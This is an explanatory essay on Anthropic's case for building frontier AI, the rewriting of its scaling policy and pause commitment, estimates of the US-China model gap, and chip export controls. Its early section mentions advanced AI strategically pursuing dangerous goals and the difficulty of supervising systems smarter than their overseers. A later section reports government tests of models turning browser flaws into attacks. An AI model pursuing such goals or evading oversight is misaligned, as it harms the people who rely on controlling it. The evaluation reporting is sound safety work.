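# Anthropic's leadership on building frontier AI, the US lead over China, and chip export controls

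## Why does Anthropic build the technology it warns about?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for its Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, now its chief rival, to start the company in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Anthropic's leaders believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They also build some of the most advanced AI in the world and press the US government to keep China from catching up.

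A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, in practice advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A scaling law describes how models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Scaling laws make chips important to companies and governments because, other things equal, whoever has more chips can train a better model.

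### The argument of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published in March of that year, gives the basic case for working at the frontier, starting from a forecast of rapid progress. Several of the company's founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. They estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times the compute of its predecessor, GPT-2, that the best models of early 2023 used perhaps 50 times more than GPT-3, and that the next five years might bring another factor of 1,000. Anthropic cautiously put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at above 10 percent. It admitted that working in the field might bias its view, but thought the stakes justified serious preparation. The forecast of rapid progress has held up. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy, it recalled that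 language models had essentially been chat programs in September 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out many-step tasks on their own.

The next premise is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems behave well. Anthropic compared supervising a system more competent than its supervisors to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, which is very hard even though the reverse is easy. Such a system could cause a disaster by strategically pursuing dangerous goals or by making an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. Competition makes both problems worse, since companies or nations in a race may deploy systems they have little reason to trust.

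From there Anthropic moved to method. Researchers cannot work out from the armchair how future systems will fail, it argued, because there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies. They have to train models, test them and revise their ideas. This does not yet show that the models must be large, so the company gave four reasons why they must:

- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little headway on them without such systems.
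- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself against a written set of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge.
- The concern is with future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

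None of this explains why a safety group could not study somebody else's models. Anthropic answers in the essay's fifth footnote that nominal access, such as the paid interface customers use to send requests to a model, is not enough. It argues that interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all require a lab to develop systems in-house. This is persuasive about customer access but less so about outsiders in general, because a developer can give them much deeper access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. But such access lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it, so a group that wants to direct its own experiments has a reason to own the models.

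Anthropic conceded that safety-minded researchers who build large models may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. But if they are too cautious, they end up studying systems far behind the frontier, and their research slows when it is most needed. The company cited Claude as an example of balancing these risks. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also kept most of its work on raw capability unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

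The episode shows that a lab can get the research benefits of a large model without selling it. The four reasons are all reasons to train and study such models. Releasing them needs a separate reason, most obviously the need to pay for the next model.

The essay also considers the possibility that AI safety is unsolvable. In that case, Anthropic wrote, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI, and the company should gather evidence that safety techniques fail and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. If the problem were nearly unsolvable, the answer might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued. Anthropic warned that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so it proposed to act as though it might be in a bad case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It did not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

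### Near the frontier, or ahead of it

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, argued in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work depends on staying close to the frontier. The piece is a personal essay, not a company commitment. He wrote that Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it could not find enough compute, botched a major training run or missed a shift in methods. Within safety constraints that might be very demanding, he called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the years before human-level AI. He also wrote that Anthropic would want to deploy such systems widely and fairly quickly, partly so that others could benefit and partly to stay viable as a business.

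By November 2026, the chief executive's case centered instead on a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices push competitors to match them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei describes the hiring mechanism in most detail. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

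He concedes "a real tension" here. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but leading also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the approach still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

The arguments made in 2023 and 2024 imply that a lab can get the research access it needs by being near the frontier, without leading. Anthropic then feared falling "far behind", and Bowman wanted to be close. A lab a few months behind the leader can study much the same behavior a few months later. That delay would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. Bowman thought greatly superhuman systems might then follow human-level ones within months or years, but that too is a reason to stay close to the frontier.

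The case for being first rests on influence and on keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The evidence for this case is mixed. Anthropic's best example of a race to the top is its September 2023 safety policy, which it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. But OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally regarded as the strongest model at the time, so Anthropic seems to have had this influence without being first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one toward better safety practice, and draws its rivals into both. That is a bad trade if even the best current safety practice is inadequate, as he thinks it is, and especially if Anthropic could exert its influence from second place.

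Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), complicates the older argument. He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time were too weak to show the relevant failures. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. This supports the claim that the serious problems appear only in highly capable systems. But it also suggests that Anthropic's early years near the frontier taught it less about those problems than the 2023 essay might have led readers to expect, even if it gained methods and experience.

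### The missing incentives and the threshold promise

Within a month of the 2023 essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak called its case on AI risk unpersuasive in his notes on it, titled *Anthropic*. He found no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the company itself. He wrote that all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Matuschak quoted a harsher judgment from Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, an organization in the AI safety community. Habryka thought the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders to be better and more careful than others once AI became dangerous. Without that trust, in his view, the company was just one more player in an arms race.

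The race to the top is an answer to the question about other labs. Matuschak's complaint about incentives was fair to the text. Anthropic had warned about competitive races and mentioned corporate governance in passing, but did not say what would hold it back when caution became expensive. The closest it came was a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organization evaluate its models.

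Anthropic acted on the first part that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarizes the policy as a promise to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. The policy did lead Anthropic to activate its third level of safeguards in May 2025, even though tests could not settle whether its models had reached the level of capability that required them. These safeguards were aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and they included classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. But by the company's own account they came at reasonable cost, so they tested its commitment far less than a pause would have.

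On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not achieve a required safeguard. Anthropic said that defining the higher levels to make compliance easy would have gone against the policy's spirit, and it restructured the policy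 instead.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause training or delay release when development got ahead of its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work.

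This is the access argument of 2023, used against the promise that originally came with it. The argument is serious because a pause by one company might well do little good. But it applies as long as any strong rival keeps going, so it can never by itself give Anthropic a reason to stop.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. A leader of the rewrite notes in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression of a hard commitment. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replies that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The escape clause weakens the charge of outright breach, but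 the plain sentence of 2023 had no such condition. Anthropic made that promise, kept it in force for about two and a half years, and withdrew it as the difficult levels approached.

By July 2026 the policy was at version 3.3, in effect since May 26. It requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not hard commitments. Version 3.1, from April, made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit. Progress on the roadmap has been uneven so far. Anthropic moved the target for one set of experimental security projects from May to September (Anthropic, 2026), but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it was almost three months early in finishing an automated system for attacking its own safeguards.

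### Who decides when to stop

With the pause commitment gone, much more depends on the company's own judgment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but still objects. He writes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that the rules Amodei favors tend to be ones Anthropic already follows, which gives it an advantage over competitors. He especially doubts evaluators who work inside the company at its invitation. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have power because the law requires them. Evaluators without that backing may end up applying for jobs at the company they are meant to check.

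Amodei has partly answered the objection about legal force. His September essay called on governments to require such evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he proposed legislation to do so. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds that the company makes sacrifices to do the right thing only some of the time.

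The sharpest challenge came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher in pretraining (the first main stage of building a language model). On September 8, 2026, he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reproduces a post in which he described Anthropic's staff as understanding the stakes but "locked in a race to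 get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

Coxon had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and at most a few months at Anthropic, and he did not work on alignment. His account carries more weight because colleagues backed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his next remark, that he believes the company is doing what it can, but it has no plan so far for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

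Anthropic told CBS that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wants to slow development without halting it. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what finding would change his mind, and no such finding appears in Anthropic's 2023 essay either. Hubinger's remark makes it hard to say that Anthropic has the sufficient evidence of safety it called for in that essay, though the remark doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

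On November 30, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its scaling policy ahead of its stock market listing. Because Anthropic was about to sell shares, the pause is some evidence against the view that it always puts commercial interests first, though the strength of that evidence depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals release in the meantime. The pause is also narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered training as well. Like the decision to hold back the first Claude, it still lets the company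 build and study its strongest models in-house.

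## How far behind did Amodei place DeepSeek, and was he right?

The case for staying ahead of authoritarian states depends partly on how far ahead the US already is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made that lead look small. It had released its language model V3 in late December and reported that the training run cost about $6 million. On January 20 it released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store and, as NBC DFW reported, roiled US markets. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17 percent, apparently because investors feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales.

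In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on January 29, Amodei called that fall baffling. He argued that V3's training cost was about what the normal trend would predict. It was new, he wrote, for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

### Scaling, cheaper training and new training

Amodei's argument rests on three dynamics. The first is scaling. In his made-up example, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

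The second dynamic is the cost curve, which tracks the falling cost of training a model with a given level of ability. Labs lower this cost by finding compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result with less compute. With a 2x multiplier, the model that solves 40 percent of the tasks costs $5 million to train instead of $10 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Companies then spend the savings on training smarter models, because smarter models are worth so much, so he did not see the falling cost as bad news for Nvidia.

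Third, the kind of training sometimes changes. Until 2023, labs mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Labs were still spending so little on this stage that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

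Amodei thought the real innovation was V3, a pretrained model. DeepSeek had improved how the model manages its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for reuse as the model generates text. It had also further developed a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. R1 added the second stage of training to V3, and in his view it essentially replicated OpenAI's reasoning model o1, probably very cheaply.

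A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that Amodei had left out R1-Zero, a companion model that DeepSeek trained to reason without first showing it worked examples. The commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. Amodei's essay doesn't discuss R1-Zero, though his ranking of the two releases may still be right about engineering.

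### Seven to ten months

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the performance of US models "7-10 months older". He was comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before the essay. DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, roughly two months before the essay, so the gap was 7 to 10 months.

The 7 to 10 months is the time between the two models' training runs. It would equal the lead only if the models were equally good, and Amodei says Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, so on his own account the lag was longer. He put V3 about 2x behind on the scaling curve, which means it performed like a model trained with half the effective compute. If costs fall 4x a year, as he guessed, a lab with a fixed budget needs six months to double its effective compute. Adding those six months would make the lag 13 to 16 months, or somewhat less because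 US labs were also raising their budgets.

The lag is shorter when measured by release dates. Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, six months before V3. Amodei was also judging his own company's product, and some of the tests he relied on were internal. Epoch AI, a research organization, provides an outside check with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5, against 134.1 for the October 2024 update of Sonnet, with overlapping margins of error. Amodei was judging an earlier V3, but the scores suggest that by the spring DeepSeek was about level with a five-month-old Sonnet.

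R1 was even closer, coming about four months after OpenAI's September 2024 preview of o1 and about one month after the full version in December. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, below the full o1's 143, so four months is probably the better estimate of the gap. Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months was reasonable for V3, but it made DeepSeek look further behind in reasoning models than it was.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

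To judge the $6 million, Amodei asked what V3 should have cost if nothing unusual had happened. At 4x a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.8 in nine months and 4 in twelve. V3 was also about 2x worse than Sonnet, which doubles the expected saving:

expected saving = 2 × 4^(months ÷ 12) = 5.7 to 8 times

He rounded this to about 8 and concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". V3 was 5 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, slightly less than the trend predicts, and 8.3 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million, slightly more than the trend predicts.

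The result depends heavily on the assumed gain of 4x a year. Amodei also cites a 2020 paper by his team that put the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68x. At that rate, the expected saving is only 3 to 3.4 times, and V3 beats the trend by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. He doesn't use the older figure because progress has probably sped up since 2020, and because it leaves out better hardware and other efficiency gains. Those are good reasons to think 1.68x is too low, but they don't establish 4x, which he presents as a guess. His conclusion requires a rate above about 3.4x a year if Sonnet cost $30 million, and at least 4.2x if it cost $50 million.

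Some evidence supports a high rate. Amodei notes that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to customers. That is a price drop of more than 6x a year, although prices also reflect profit margins and competition. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet took about eight times as much training compute as V3, but it labels the Sonnet figure speculative. An eightfold saving in compute is at the top of Amodei's range even before counting cheaper hardware. V3 was probably on the trend or a little ahead of it, not the hundredfold break that comparisons with "billions" suggested.

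Those comparisons were between the cost of one training run and the total spending of US companies. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called DeepSeek's exact figure of $5.58 million "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned chips worth about $1 billion, and he thought its total spending was not vastly different from that of US labs. He accepted the $6 million figure, but noted that outsiders could not check how much text DeepSeek had used to train V3.

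### Two predictions

Amodei thought R1 had arrived at a "crossover point". Several companies could build good reasoning models because the second stage of training was still cheap, and he expected that to change rapidly as spending rose. It had not changed by the end of 2025, when DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, all had models that scored above the original o1 on Epoch AI's index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. It found that the model still trailed leading US models, but that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. If Amodei meant only that few companies would match the best models, his prediction held up better. Epoch found that US developers had built every model at the frontier from 2023 through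 the end of 2025.

In a footnote he also predicted that export controls would make the gap between DeepSeek's computing clusters and those of US companies "grow greatly" with the next generation. The evidence mostly supports him on the supply of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a projection that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But that comparison leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad, and Anthropic used it to argue for tighter controls.

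Estimates for single training runs are less clear. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used about 90 times as much compute as R1. Grok 4, released that July, used only about 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September. Several of these numbers are speculative, and the size of a company's cluster can't be determined from a single run. But the estimates don't show the gap in training runs growing during 2025.

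### Measurements since 2025

In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind US ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later studies estimated the gap in months. Some of these studies compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The second comparison is an imperfect substitute for the first because, although the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, US companies release some too, and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed.

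The most detailed official measurement is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results and plotted ability against release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

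*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, matched open models with earlier closed models of similar cybersecurity skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that on 70 narrow tests GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. AISI's broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had relied on outside data for its estimate of the gap.

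| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the overall frontier | 3 months on average |
| December 2025 | AISI | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| May 14, 2026 | Anthropic | Chinese and US models | "At least several months" |
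| May 29, 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

Anthropic's figure is vague enough to fit all the measurements around it easily. The company called such estimates "necessarily uncertain", and the spread in the table supports that.

A single index can produce different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI reports its four-month lag alongside an average gap of 8 points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so the lag in months depends on the choice of earlier model and on whether a new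 one has just come out.

### Kimi K3

Estimates of the gap fell quickly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public US models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had written that China had caught up.

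A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, found K3 well behind the leading models. The two institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it outperformed GLM-5.2. The tests were few and covered only cybersecurity, so they don't rule out a smaller gap in other areas.

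K3's ranking also soon slipped. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it fell from third on Artificial Analysis's intelligence ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. DeepSeek then narrowed the gap again. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst calculated that its V4.1 Flash trailed the top US model by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, where the gap had been 15 percent early in the year. The Chinese report 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

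Some now expect the gap to widen. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects gaps of 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, which is also a projection rather than a measurement.

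### Why the measures disagree

The size of the gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but CAISI put the lag at eight months using its own. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, it scored 44 percent against 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and scores near the top of an easy test bunch together. Models 3 percent apart on LiveBench could therefore differ greatly on harder work. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes cherry-picking less likely.

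Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 19 on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was a good model that did better on benchmarks than in practice. He noted that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Amodei made a similar point about V3 in 2025, writing that scaling numbers didn't capture Claude's strengths in real coding and conversation. He was describing his own product, but later tests of V4 Pro and K3 give his general point some support.

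Public comparisons also miss models that companies haven't released. A commenter in the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.6 about two months after its release. A reply pointed out that Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos, in-house in February, and put the true gap at about six months. Both estimates can be right, since the first compares the models customers can use and the second compares what the labs can build. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which began in November 2026, could shrink the public gap without any progress in China.

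Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show how much Chinese progress relies on the US, which matters for a policy of slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US, including through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). They ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on US models, a US slowdown would slow China too. If it doesn't, a seven-month lead lets US labs delay by at most seven months without falling behind.

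## Would limits on chip sales keep China behind?

A lead of a few months could disappear quickly if China got many more chips. Anthropic's leaders therefore put great weight on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei reasoned as follows:

1. Labs spend efficiency gains on smarter models, so cheaper training does not reduce the need for chips.
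2. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several US companies will have that many chips. China's own chips won't compete with American ones any time soon, so China can only get there with US technology.
4. Well-enforced export controls therefore decide whether one bloc or two has such AI.

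He thought that if both sides had it, China could put more talent, capital and focus into military uses and might take a commanding lead. If only the US and its allies had it, their advantage might be temporary, but AI that helps build better AI could make it last.

Companies have kept spending as he expected. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2x a year since 2018. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years.

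It is still uncertain when very powerful AI will arrive. In the op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), the latter a former deputy national security adviser, wrote that AI would likely surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028. This forecast is less specific than the earlier one but compatible with it, and the earlier one's deadline is still a year away.

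Amodei's claim holds if it is about compute, but "millions of chips" turned out to be a poor threshold. In McGuire's middle projection, Huawei makes 1 million AI chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, so China reaches millions by count. But these chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's B300. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the US.

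The last step of the argument is the weakest. Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips, but in 2026 Beijing itself blocked some imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chan says that limited capital also holds Chinese labs back. The choice between one bloc and two is also less stark than it sounds. A China that is eight months behind gets the same ability eight months later, unless the leader pulls away through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems.

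### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei denied it, starting from reports that the company had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. In some interviews he had called them all H100s, which he corrected in the essay. The reported stock was a mix of three types:

- Washington had banned sales of the H100 to China since its release, so DeepSeek must have obtained any H100s through smuggling. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.
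- Nvidia could sell the H800 under the first controls, from 2022, until an update banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek's probably shipped before then.
- The H20, which is less efficient for training but better for running finished models, was still legal. Amodei wanted to ban it.

Amodei argued that if the controls did nothing, DeepSeek would have had a full fleet of H100s. He also guessed that it still had a third to half as many chips as the major US labs, so it was no surprise that its talented engineers had built a strong model. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls had failed, but it also means that DeepSeek offered little evidence that they worked, since by his account they had not yet left the company much shorter of chips than its rivals.

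He expected the controls to matter more at a larger scale. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $100 billion or even $10 billion. Known and alleged cases have since well exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion in servers. A headline carried on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

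The largest breach involved manufacturing. McGuire writes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in Huawei's AI chips, in 2023 and 2024. More can get past the controls than Amodei implied, though these cases were eventually discovered. Even $7 billion is small compared with what US companies spend in a year.

### How large is the compute gap?

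Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic had asked the White House in March 2025 to tighten chip controls, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. That December, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). China had talent and more than enough electricity, and in 2024 it added over ten times as much generating capacity as the US.

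Chhabra considered limits on chipmaking equipment even more important than limits on chips. Buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, whereas a full set of chipmaking equipment provides years of production and is very hard to copy. He called for the US and its allies to ban sales of this equipment to anyone in China, and urged the US government not to allow H200 sales there. Six days later, the administration announced that it would allow H200 sales to China.

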